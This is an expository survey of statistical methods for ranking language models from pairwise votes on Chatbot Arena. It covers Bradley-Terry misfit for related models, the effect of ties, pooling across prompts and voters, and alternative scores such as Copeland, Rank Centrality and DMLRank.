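The main data are 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. The multipliers were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%.

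There are only 17 version pairs, from 12 model families, and 49 size pairs, from 21. To account for the small number of families, Bakshi and colleagues resampled whole families, which gave intervals of 1.20 to 1.76 for versions, 1.14 to 1.34 for sizes and 1.01 to 1.19 for models from the same lab. Resampling voters gave narrower intervals, so the limited number of families adds more uncertainty than repeat voting does.

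A second check compares direct and indirect estimates of the log-odds for model i against model j, without using fitted scores. The direct estimate uses only the votes between i and j. Under the formula, log-odds add along a chain, so the results of i and j against any shared opponent c also imply a log-odds for i against j. Averaging these implied values over all shared opponents, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an indirect estimate that uses none of the direct votes. If the formula holds, plotting one estimate against the other for many pairs should give a line with a slope of 1.

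The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for pairs of versions, 1.23 for pairs of sizes and 1.10 for pairs from the same lab. Bakshi and colleagues also matched the unrelated pairs to the related ones by score gap, because related models tend to have close scores and even unrelated pairs with close scores have slopes slightly above 1, which could exaggerate the difference. After matching, the unrelated slope was still between 0.98 and 1.00.

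Votes between Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters clearly depart from the formula. The larger model won 64.7% of 7,797 direct votes, excluding ties, but under the formula the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about half a percentage point with this many votes, compared with the observed 4.4 points.

**Timing.** Arena shows new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. Unusual prompts or voters in those weeks could alone make related pairs look different from other pairs. But the multipliers were still 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13 when every model had a separate score each week, so that each pair was compared only with opponents from the same week. Unrelated models that entered the platform within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The drift that Elo ratings pick up is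 therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

Votes on a pair of models vary more around the fit than independent votes would, which statisticians call overdispersion. The squared errors were 1.71 times as large as expected in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in a 2025 dataset. Repeat voters with stable tastes would cause this, as would drift or any remaining misfit. If correlated votes caused all of it, intervals that treat the votes as independent would need to be about 31% wider in 2024 and 6% wider in 2025. Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the overdispersion by dividing their test statistics by 1.71 and 1.13. The 2024 statistic fell from 177.6 to 104, where about 3 would be normal, and the p-value remained below 10⁻²¹.

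### How ties change the multipliers

Related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions, 43% between sizes and 35% between unrelated models. The multipliers above leave out ties, so they describe only the voters who picked a winner. The table shows the results with ties included.

| Votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
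| 2024, ties as a third outcome (Davidson) | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2024, ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Related pairs tie more often, so Arena's rule of counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their win rates further toward 50%, which partly cancels their greater decisiveness. The third row uses that rule, so it is the best guide to the error on Arena's own leaderboard, where the formula understates gaps between related models by about 6% to 19%.

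The version multiplier is the least stable. It is 1.43 when the Davidson fit includes only plain ties and 1.21 when it also includes "both are bad" votes. The size and same-lab multipliers change little between the two fits.

The last row comes from a later release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, from April to July 2025. All three multipliers are above 1, and a joint test of whether they differ from 1 gives a p-value of 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for extra scatter. The new data agree with the old, but there are too few votes to show on their own that any one kind of relation matters. With the 50-vote minimum used for 2024, for example, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37, which includes 1.

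### Why near-copies might be easier to judge

Bakshi and colleagues trace their prediction to an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose people choose between two recordings of the same piece of music. Their choice depends on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more consistently than its overall appeal would suggest. Choosing between either recording and a quite different piece is a matter of taste, so people split more evenly.

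Thurstone's version of the formula expresses this as correlated noise. An answer's appeal on a given occasion is its model's score plus a random part. If the random parts of two models have correlation ρ, and those of unrelated models have correlation ρ₀, the pair's decisiveness is

k = √( (1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ) )

If unrelated models have no correlation, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions of the same model, and a multiplier of 1.12 corresponds to a correlation of 0.20 between models from the same lab.

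The answers partly support the idea. In the 2025 data, pairs whose answers used more similar words were more decisive, by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation of similarity. Once the fit included this measure, family labels added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, similar formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar wording did, and family labels still improved the fit. In both releases, similar wording and formatting were better predictors than similar meaning. These are only associations, since models from one family also share training and may attract similar prompts.

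Votes between near-copies are more decisive than the scores imply, which doesn't fit well with Xing's explanation that voters pay uneven attention to different pairs. Near-copies should be the hardest pairs to tell apart, so limited attention should make these votes less decisive than the scores imply.

Ties may explain part of this contradiction. Voters who see no difference between two similar answers often call a tie, so the remaining votes come from people who noticed one. But the multipliers for related models stay above 1 even when ties count as half wins, so ties don't explain all of it. Inattention could still explain misfit among unrelated pairs. In Xing's data, the cyclic part exceeded the level expected from noise by the most on coding prompts (8.1% against 4.5%), although the excess was not significant (p = 0.088). The multipliers for related models were no larger on code than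 on other prompts, which suggests that they have a different cause. Neither dataset is enough to determine the cause, because pooling votes from different prompts and voters could also produce both patterns.

### The size of the error

For a misfit of a given size, the test statistic grows in proportion to the number of votes, so a large statistic can come from a small misfit. The 2024 statistic of 177.6 for related models corresponds to an improvement of about 0.00008 in the average penalty per vote. The improvement is so small partly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and the multipliers don't directly affect those votes.

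The order of the leaderboard barely changes when the fit allows for family relations. Bakshi and colleagues compared the plain scores with scores from a formula with six extra parameters, a decisiveness and a tie multiplier for each kind of relation, and found a rank correlation of 0.9999. The average model moved by 2.2 Arena points, the largest change was 8 points, and no model moved more than three places. No two versions or sizes of the same model changed places. A different correction, based on how similar the answers are, moved models in the 2025 data by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers are unlike any other model's.

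The multipliers mean that strong stochastic transitivity, which guarantees that a uniform schedule gives the right order, fails when votes between related models are more decisive than the formula predicts. For example, the formula predicts that the large Llama 3 beats an unrelated model scoring just below the small Llama 3 about 60% of the time, but the large Llama 3 beats the small one 64.7% of the time. The small Llama 3 therefore does worse against the large one than the lower-scoring unrelated model does. This hardly affects the ranking. In a pool of 129 models that all meet equally often, 4.4 percentage points against one opponent change the small model's average win rate by about 0.03 percentage points, or roughly 0.3 Arena points, so only nearly tied models could change places.

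These corrections could not have revealed every kind of error in the ranking. Like the correlated-performance formula that Ameli and colleagues fitted, they always predict that the higher-scoring model wins a majority of votes, so the ranking stays stable across these formulas partly because they share that assumption. Methods that can represent a cycle provide better evidence. The extension of Elo that Tang and colleagues tried did not improve prediction. When Bakshi and colleagues tested a similar method with four extra numbers per model on held-out votes, it reduced the average penalty by at most 0.0002, and it did worse on pairs that were not in its training data. If large cycles were common among Arena's models, these methods should have improved prediction more.

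Forecasts for a single pair are less reliable. On held-out 2024 votes between related models, the log-odds from plain scores had to be scaled up by 9% to match the results, or by 4% with the decisiveness multipliers added. Related models are typically about 87 Arena points apart, and at that gap a 10% error in the log-odds changes the predicted win rate by around one percentage point. The tie multipliers accounted for 0.00091 of the total gain of 0.00096 per vote in overall prediction.

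It is not yet clear whether this method can correct future leaderboards. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to related pairs in the 2025 data. The gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero, and the multipliers tended to overcorrect. The best single multiplier for all related pairs was 1.11 in the 2025 data, compared with 1.15 estimated from the 2024 votes.

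The error matters most to a company that wants to know whether its new model beats the previous one, because the two models are related. Bakshi and colleagues simulated such decisions from their fitted formula. With 1,000 votes comparing the new model with unrelated opponents, the plain formula's estimate of the head-to-head win rate was typically off by 3.0 percentage points, and more of these votes could not bring the error below about 2.5. With 1,000 votes comparing the two models directly, the error was 1.5 points, and about 260 direct votes were enough to match the 3.0-point error.

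## Votes pooled from different prompts and voters

The tests on real votes used a single win rate for each pair of models, averaged over all the site's prompts and voters. These averages can violate the Bradley-Terry formula even if the formula holds exactly for every kind of prompt.

### How pooling breaks a true formula

Suppose half of the prompts are hard, and models A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0 on them. The other half are so easy that voters have no preference between any two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly within each half.

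| Pair | Demanding prompts | Easy prompts | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| B against C | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| A against C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

From the two pooled rates of 69%, the formula predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. A wins only half of the easy prompts, so it cannot win more than 75% of the pooled votes, however much better it is than C. The formula ignores this limit because it adds log-odds along the chain from A to B to C. If voters see every pair equally often, the fit underestimates A against B at 65% and overestimates A against C at 78%. Real pairs can show this pattern, as GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat did on Python games and film recommendations.

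*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves an exact condition for the formula to hold. The condition amounts to applying Xing's loop test to each prompt separately. The votes on demanding prompts and the votes on easy prompts both pass the test, but the pooled votes fail it.

The size of the error depends on the gaps between the models' scores. If the scores on the demanding prompts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so that neighbours are 52 Arena points apart, the formula predicts a pooled rate of 57.4% for A against C, and the true rate is 57.3%. This kind of pooling therefore hardly matters for closely matched models, but it does matter when one model is far better than another on some prompts and no better on the rest.

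Pooling also preserves the models' order in this example. If A scores at least as high as B on every kind of prompt, A does at least as well as B against every opponent on each kind, and therefore also on average. The pooled votes then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and a uniform schedule ranks the models correctly.

Pooling votes can distort the order of the models when that order differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt. The models' scores are 2, 1 and 0 in the order A, B, C for the first kind, B, C, A for the second, and C, A, B for the third. The Bradley-Terry formula holds for each kind, but in the pooled votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53% of the time.

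### Averaging win rates or averaging scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are such disagreements, a pooled fit ranks models by average win rate. The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a vote but is left out of the fit, such as the topic or the voter's taste.

An operator could instead average each model's scores over the contexts, which can produce a different ranking from pooling the votes. Suppose A scores 1 unit above B on 70% of prompts and 3 units below B on the other 30%. A's average score is then 0.2 lower than B's. But A wins 73% of the votes on the first group and 5% on the second, which is 52.6% overall, so A ranks first on the leaderboard. The size of B's lead on the second group has a limited effect because B's share of the votes there cannot exceed 100%.

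In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), Aiyer and Shao work out what data are needed to rank models by average score. With one vote per person and task, only the average win probability can be estimated, however many people vote. To estimate a score gap, the same person must compare the same two models on the same task several times. One of their estimators takes W wins in d votes and computes H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With a single vote this is +1 or −1, so its average is the win rate minus the loss rate. With more votes, its average approaches the log-odds. If a person prefers one model 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.20. The estimator then averages 0.80 with one vote and 2.01 with ten.

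They prove that the worst-case number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' average scores. But Arena collects almost no repeats, because the site draws a new pair for every prompt.

The average score also rests on a strong assumption. Aiyer and Shao use the same known constant for everyone to convert score gaps into log-odds, so their method treats very consistent votes as a sign of strong preference, even when they come from a careful voter with a mild preference. Average win rates avoid this problem, but they can't distinguish a model that most people slightly prefer from one that a few people strongly need.

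### Rankings by language and task

Moondra and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a public Arena release with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking, then separate rankings for each language, language family and task, and for combinations of language or family with task. They left out groups with fewer than 50 votes, which gave 389 rankings. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families. Grok-4 ranked third globally but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings for single tasks predicted votes only slightly better than the global ranking.

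The evidence for these differences is weaker than it appears, because Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. When a group has only 50 votes, the fit has more scores than votes, so it can reproduce nearly all the votes by setting the scores far apart. The paper measures agreement within a group by the spread between its top and bottom scores, which sampling noise also widens. Random groups had smaller spreads than the language groups, but that comparison rules out noise only if the random groups were equally small. Most languages have far fewer votes than any of the ten tasks, so noise alone could make language look more important than task.

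They also report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with another voter's opposite vote on the same pair of models. That is normal for a leaderboard. If one model beats another 64% of the time, the 36% of votes for the losing model cancel an equal number for the winning one, so 72% of the votes cancel even if every voter follows the formula exactly.

Their claim that Arena's first and fiftieth models are statistically indistinguishable is wrong by Arena's own scale. They note that only 50 points separated the two in May 2026 and convert that gap to a 53% win rate for the first model. But their conversion uses powers of e where Arena uses powers of 10. On Arena's scale, 50 points mean a 57% win rate, which enough votes can easily distinguish from an even split. In their own fit, the two models are 268 points apart, which means a win rate of 82% on Arena's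 scale and 66% even with their conversion.

The proposed alternative to a single ranking is a small set of rankings, called a portfolio. A ranking covers a vote if the probability it gives the actual winner meets a chosen threshold. The algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21% at the same threshold. When the threshold is 65%, the five come from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge.

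That coverage is not evidence that voters fall into five like-minded groups. Five random rankings with widely spaced scores would each favour the winner in about half the votes, so all five would miss only one vote in 32 and together they would cover about 97%. The method matches each vote to a ranking after the result is known, but a person choosing a model has to know in advance which ranking to follow. Predicting new votes from the prompt's language alone would be a better test.

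### Rankings for single voters

Voters' tastes could also differ. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the global one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry fit. They conclude that the global ranking is a poor guide for most people.

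Noise could explain much of this. The users averaged 59 prompts each, or about six battles per model, so even under good conditions a score would have a standard error of around 140 Arena points. A model that wins one battle in five has a 26% chance of losing all six, which would leave it with no finite Bradley-Terry score. Elo limits such extremes because it starts every model at the same rating and moves it gradually. That is a simpler explanation for the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 than Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that the Bradley-Terry fit is more sensitive to individual preferences. Their tests compare the correlations with zero, but a better baseline would be the correlation that 59 votes from randomly chosen users produce, because any shortfall from it would reflect personal taste.

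### Scores that depend on the prompt

An operator can let each model's score vary with the prompt instead of splitting the votes into groups. Avelar Menendez and colleagues did this for ten models in the same Arena release, using its ten prompt tags, such as code, maths and creativity. They left out ties and gave each model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt. They then computed a rank set for each model on a given kind of prompt.

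Ranking models separately for different mixtures of prompt tags reveals specialists. On a mixture representing complex coding, Qwen-Max ranked 2nd, with a rank set of 1 to 3, and Grok-4 ranked last, with no other rank in its set. On a creative mixture, Grok-4 ranked first, again with no other rank in its set, and Qwen-Max ranked 9th, with a rank set of 4 to 10. The data support a real reversal, which a single score per model would average away.

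Separate rankings are less precise. For prompts with a single tag, the rank sets contain 6.8 of the ten possible ranks on average, and their guarantee holds only for one model at a time. Splitting votes into G equal groups makes each group's intervals √G times as wide, so four groups double the width. The release that Moondra and colleagues used averages about 770 decisive votes per language. With 52 models, that is about 30 battles per model, and a 95% interval would extend roughly 125 points either side of a score. Their global top 15 all lie within 108 points of one another.

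Adding adjustments for tags uses the votes more efficiently than fitting each group separately, because every vote on a code prompt helps to estimate the code adjustment, whatever the prompt's other tags are. With ten models and ten tags, the fit estimates 99 numbers, compared with nine for plain Bradley-Terry and over 9,000 for separate fits to all 1,024 combinations of tags. But this approach also assumes that the effects of tags simply add up, which can be false too.

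In a second analysis, Avelar Menendez and colleagues modeled the scores of five older models as straight-line functions of prompt length. The fitted scores put Vicuna-7b, a small early open model, first on prompts above 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process. The rank sets, however, were less definite at long lengths. They included only first place for GPT-4-1106 on prompts below 240 tokens, but all five ranks for every model above 1,127 tokens.

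*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and output a score for every model on the leaderboard. The trained model can use votes on some prompts to score similar ones, so nobody has to define categories. The scores for a particular prompt still depend on how well the trained model generalises from other prompts.

### When a large minority gets nothing

A pooled ranking can also serve users badly in a way that win rates can't show. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical populations choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. In both populations, the earlier letter wins every pair by 60% to 40%, so the win rates are identical and the fit gives the same order, a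 to f.

If each user tries the top three models, 40% of users in the first population will try only their three least favourite models, while everyone in the second will try their favourite. The win rates satisfy strong transitivity in both cases, so none of the tests described so far could distinguish the two populations.

Haghtalab and colleagues use local stability, a condition from work on electing committees. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, more than the 33% allowed. Moving f to second place would solve the problem.

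They tested the condition on simulated users, since Arena's public votes don't reveal anyone's full ranking. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user received one category's ranking with some random changes, and larger categories had more users. When the changes were small, the pooled ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. When they were moderate, it did so only for the top five, and when they were large, it never did.

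The simulation shows that Arena's ranking could leave out a large group, but the cause in this case is fairly harmless. The model missing from the top five was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked sixth overall but first in the two largest categories, which together held 30% of users. The second choice in one of those categories was the final Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, and the second choice in the other was the model ranked second overall. These users would therefore have found something they liked almost as much. Local stability depends on how many people prefer an outside model, not on how strongly they prefer it. The simulation also treats each category as a separate group of people, though one person may ask about both code and poetry.

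Their alternative builds the ranking in stages. At each stage it samples users, asks them to compare several models, sets aside the users the current list already serves well, and chooses the next models for the rest. One version is proven to limit the share of users who prefer an outside model to the top k to at most roughly 64/k, but this guarantees nothing for lists of 64 models or fewer. In the simulation, both that version and a simpler one without a proof satisfied local stability at every list length.

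The method needs more comparisons from each voter than Arena collects. In sample runs, the typical user answered 24 comparisons in the version with a proof and five in the simpler version, and some users answered as many as 95 and 45, respectively. The method must also choose each user's pairs based on that user's earlier answers, so an operator can't apply it to existing votes.

### What the average depends on

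Every summary averages over something, and averaging over the prompts people actually send is sensible for someone who wants one model for a similar mix of tasks. With equal weight for every pair, the pooled ranking shows how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen Arena prompt. The pooled score may be a poor guide for someone who needs a model only for Arabic or for code.

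The average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose A wins 70% of votes against B on code and 40% on writing. A ranks above B only if code makes up more than a third of the votes. The mix also changes the size of a lead. In the example with demanding and easy prompts, A leads B by 347 Arena points on the demanding ones. In pooled votes, A's win rate against B implies a lead of 246 points if 80% of the prompts are demanding, 139 points if half are, and 53 points if 20% are.

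The ranking also depends on who votes. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, Arena's data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote. The French government's arena, *compar:IA* (2026), had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 from a mostly French-speaking public. If its ranking differed from Arena's, both could be correct averages over their own users. The operator's choices also affect the ranking, such as the cap on repeated prompts and the inclusion of battles from direct chat.

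The average has a single meaning only if every pair of models is compared on the same mix of prompts. Suppose A and B are identical, and each beats C 88% of the time on demanding prompts and half the time on easy ones. A is compared with C in a month when 80% of prompts are demanding, and B is compared with C in a month when 20% are. If A and B are never compared directly, the fit puts A 193 points above B. Giving every pair equal weight does not help, because it leaves the mix of prompts within each pair unchanged. The operator would also have to weight the votes by kind of prompt, which requires knowing which kinds matter and having enough votes on each.

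## Ranking by win rates instead of a fitted curve

The average win rate means the same thing whether or not voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because its definition uses only the win matrix. The same is true of several other scores, but they all measure different things and can rank different models first.

### One win matrix, three rankings

With n models and win-matrix entries P_ij, the average win rate of model i is

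(1/(n − 1)) Σ_j P_ij

where the sum runs over the other models. The Copeland score, which dates from 1951, is the number of opponents that a model beats in more than half of their votes, with half a point for an exact tie.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores models with a random walk. At each step, the walk picks another model at random and moves to it with the probability that it beats the current model. Otherwise, the walk stays put. With n models, the chance of a step from i to j is P_ji / (n − 1). A model's score is the long-run share of time that the walk spends there. If some pairs have never met, the divisor is instead the largest number of opponents that any model has faced.

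This invented win matrix gives the row model's win rate against the column model.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 30% | 99% |
| C | 45% | 70% | – | 55% |
| D | 45% | 1% | 45% | – |

Each score has a different winner.

| Model | Average win rate | Opponents beaten (Copeland) | Share of the walk (Rank Centrality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0% | 3 | 28.9% |
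| B | 58.0% | 1 | 27.7% |
| C | 56.7% | 2 | 30.4% |
| D | 30.3% | 0 | 12.9% |

A has the highest Copeland score because it beats every other model, and the score ignores how narrow those wins are. B has the highest average win rate because it almost always beats D. Those wins help B less in Rank Centrality, because the random walk is at D only 13% of the time and so seldom moves from D to B. C gains more from beating B 70% of the time, because the walk is often at B. In general, Rank Centrality gives more weight to a win over a strong model than to a win over a weak one.

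The three scores can disagree like this only when strong stochastic transitivity fails. When it holds, one model in any pair, say A, does at least as well as the other, B, against every opponent. A's average win rate and Copeland score then cannot be lower than B's. The walk is also at least as likely to move to A as to B from any other model, and no more likely to leave A than B, so it spends at least as much time at A. This argument assumes that every pair's win rate is known.

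### How many votes counting needs

The simplest way to estimate the order by average win rate is to count each model's wins. Shah and Wainwright analyse this method in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, assuming that every pair has the same expected number of battles. They call it the Copeland method, but they count total wins, so it estimates the order by average win rate.

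Their guarantee depends on Δ, the gap in average win rate between the models ranked k and k + 1, and on N, roughly the number of battles per model. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / N)

then counting finds the correct top k with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴. The win matrix can be anything, including one full of cycles. They also prove a limit in the other direction. If the gap is only a seventh of √(log n / N), then for any method there is a win matrix on which it picks the wrong top k at least one time in seven. This holds even if the analyst knows that the Bradley-Terry formula is true.

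Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the guarantee and the limit are far apart. For 100 models and a gap of one percentage point, the guarantee requires about 2.9 million battles per model, while the limit rules out success only below about 940. Separating two chosen models by two standard errors at that gap takes about 20,000 battles each, close to the average in the Arena data that Tang and colleagues studied. Among closely matched models, one percentage point is about 7 Arena points.

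Getting the whole order right is harder. With 100 models, at least two neighbours must have average win rates within about one percentage point of each other, because all the rates lie between 0 and 1. Shah and Wainwright also show how much easier the task becomes if the operator tolerates mistakes. The difficulty of finding a top ten with at most one wrong model depends on the gap between the 9th and 12th models.

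One simulation compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for the Bradley-Terry formula, on finding the top 125 of 500 items. Both methods succeeded when the votes followed the logistic or normal curve. When the votes only satisfied strong transitivity, or mixed two groups of voters with opposite tastes, Spectral MLE often failed and counting made no errors. This is weaker evidence against Arena's method than it looks, because every pair in the simulation had the same number of votes. In that case the plain Bradley-Terry fit orders the items by total wins, exactly as counting does, so it would have made no errors there either.

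Counting also did better on three small sets of human judgments with known answers, such as which of two piano keys had the higher pitch. Each set had 184 to 408 comparisons.

### What Rank Centrality and Copeland need

Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula is true, and let w = e^s for a model with score s. Then j beats i with probability w_j / (w_i + w_j). If the walk's time shares are proportional to w, the flow from i to j is proportional to w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j), and the flow from j to i is the same. The shares therefore stay constant, and their logarithms are the Bradley-Terry scores. This works even if many pairs have no battles, as long as chains of battles connect all the models.

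Negahban and colleagues simulated comparisons among 400 items that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, comparing each item with about 60 others chosen at random. As votes per pair increased, the errors of Rank Centrality and the Bradley-Terry fit shrank together toward zero. The error from ranking items by win rate did not, because some items had faced harder opponents.

Their error bound for Rank Centrality grows when few pairs link one group of models to another, as might happen between old and new models on a leaderboard. It also grows with the ratio of the largest strength w to the smallest, raised to the power 5/2. For a leaderboard that spans 400 Arena points, this ratio is 10 and the factor is about 316. The bound is probably much larger than the actual error here, since Rank Centrality matched the Bradley-Terry fit in the simulation, which used the same ratio.

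These results assume the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* proves that Rank Centrality finds an optimal ranking if the formula holds. This is a stricter condition than the low-noise condition that suffices for win counting. On an incomplete table, Rank Centrality can repeat the fit's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' five-model example, the four scheduled pairs form a line. The walk must cross each link equally often in both directions, so the ratio of the time it spends at two linked models equals their win odds. The scores are therefore identical to the Bradley-Terry scores, and model 3 again ranks above model 2, even though model 2 beats it.

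Rank Centrality is also sensitive to records with few results. On results from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American car-racing series, it ranked two drivers who had entered only one race each first and second. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding an imaginary win to each side of every pair that has met, which moves win rates based on few results toward 50%.

The Copeland score, which counts the opponents a model beats in a majority of votes, makes the weakest assumptions about the win matrix. If weak stochastic transitivity holds and no pair is exactly even, it ranks the models in the order that agrees with every majority. But it needs enough votes to identify the majority winner of every pair, and near-even pairs need many. If one model beats another 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 votes between them for the observed majority to be right 95% of the time.

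Errors in close pairs also bias the count. Zhang (2026) shows in *Ranking with Confidence* that the observed count estimates the expected number of observed majorities, which can differ from the number of true majorities. A model that beats each of 99 rivals 51% of the time has a true score of 99, but with 100 votes per pair its expected score is only about 57. The count may not follow a normal distribution either. Zhang builds intervals from an upper bound on the count's variance and expects the extra width to make up for both problems. A raw count also penalises a model that has met few opponents, because it gets no credit for pairs without votes.

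### Scores as functions of win probabilities

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, put scores of this kind into one framework. They define a generalized average ranking score (GARS) as

θ = the average over prompts x of F(μ(x))

Here μ(x) is the table of outcome probabilities for every pair on prompt x, and F is any known, smooth function that turns that table into scores. Their estimation method, DMLRank, is named after debiased machine learning, a set of statistical techniques for getting valid confidence intervals from flexible predictors.

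For the average win rate, F only adds and averages, so the operator gets the same result by averaging over prompts before or after applying F. For other scores, the order matters. In the earlier example, A is slightly better than B on 70% of prompts and much worse on the rest. A leads in the pooled votes, but a Bradley-Terry GARS averages the per-prompt scores and puts B first.

The ranking also depends on what the analyst records about each prompt. If x does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt in that example, μ(x) is the pooled win rate for every prompt and A comes first. So for every score except those that only average probabilities, recording more about the prompts can change the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate.

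### Why predicted probabilities need a correction

Each Arena prompt has a vote on only one pair of models, so computing μ(x) requires predicting the outcomes for all the other pairs. Frauen and colleagues train a classifier to make these predictions from the prompt's features and the identities of the two models. Applying F to the predictions and averaging the results gives what they call the plug-in estimator.

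This estimator inherits the classifier's errors. Classifiers usually pull their predictions for pairs with little data toward the overall average, because this lowers the total error. The resulting errors are biased in one direction, so they do not cancel across prompts. An interval based only on how much the predicted scores vary between prompts also ignores the classifier's uncertainty, so it is far too narrow.

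DMLRank corrects the plug-in estimate with the actual votes. Leaving aside the sum over pairs, the estimate averages the following over prompts:

F(μ̂(x)) + J (y − μ̂(x)) / π(x)

Hats mark predictions. The vote y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, π(x) is the probability that the pair received a vote on this prompt, and J is the rate at which the score changes with that pair's win probability. The second term is zero for pairs without a vote.

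When 20 models are ranked by average win rate, J is 1/19. If the classifier predicts that A beats B 55% of the time and the true rate is 65%, the plug-in estimate understates A's average by 10/19, or about 0.53 percentage points. The term y − μ̂ averages 0.10 on prompts with a vote on this pair. If one prompt in 190 has such a vote, dividing by π multiplies the term by 190. Averaged over all prompts, the correction adds 0.10/19, exactly the missing amount. If the prediction is right, the correction averages zero.

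For a curved F, J gives only a linear approximation, which leaves an error proportional to the square of the prediction error. The theorem therefore requires the classifier's error to shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of prompts. If the operator does not know π, the estimate of it must be similarly accurate. The data must also meet two conditions that no correction can replace: every pair must have some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt, and, given the prompt, the choice of pair must not depend on how the voter would judge it.

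Frauen and colleagues split the data into parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that the classifier cannot memorise the votes later used to correct its predictions. They compute each score's standard error from the variance of the corrected values across prompts. They then widen the confidence intervals to cover all the scores at once, using either simulated draws of the largest error or a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of scores.

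Sargent and colleagues' PP-Rank similarly corrects a judge's predictions with human votes, but it estimates the Bradley-Terry fit under equal sampling. DMLRank instead gives the judge's predicted probabilities to the classifier as an extra feature. A good judge improves the classifier's predictions, and the classifier should learn to ignore a bad one. The correction applies either way, so the intervals do not rely on the judge being accurate.

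### Two scores with familiar names

One of the GARS functions is named after Bradley-Terry, but when the formula is false, it estimates something different from what Arena estimates. On each prompt, it takes the log-odds for every pair, averaged over the two display orders, and solves the equal-weight least-squares problem that Xing uses to approximate the maximum-likelihood fit. If the formula is true, the function recovers the true scores exactly.

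Lopsided pairs can make the maximum-likelihood and least-squares fits disagree. In the win matrix above, the maximum-likelihood fit with equal sampling puts B about 7 Arena points ahead of C, while the least-squares fit puts B 117 points ahead. If B's win rate against D falls from 99% to 94%, the maximum-likelihood fit puts C first by about 2 points, while the least-squares fit still has B first by 37. B's log-odds against D fall from 4.6 to 2.8, but they are still large enough to dominate its least-squares score. At a win rate of 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the analyst must cap the probabilities.

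The Rank Centrality function in Frauen and colleagues also differs from the original. Their walk moves to a different model at every step, because the function divides the chance of each move by the current model's total chance of losing. The walk therefore no longer stays for extra steps at a model that seldom loses. With only two models, it spends half its time at each, whatever the win rates.

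This version can get the order wrong even under strong transitivity. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 95%, and B beats C 55%. The original walk spends 57% of its time at A, 32% at B and 11% at C. The modified walk spends 37% at A, 41% at B and 22% at C, so it ranks B first. Most of A's losses are to B, so nine in ten departures from A go to B. Negahban and colleagues had tested this rule among older methods, and its error in their simulation persisted as votes accumulated.

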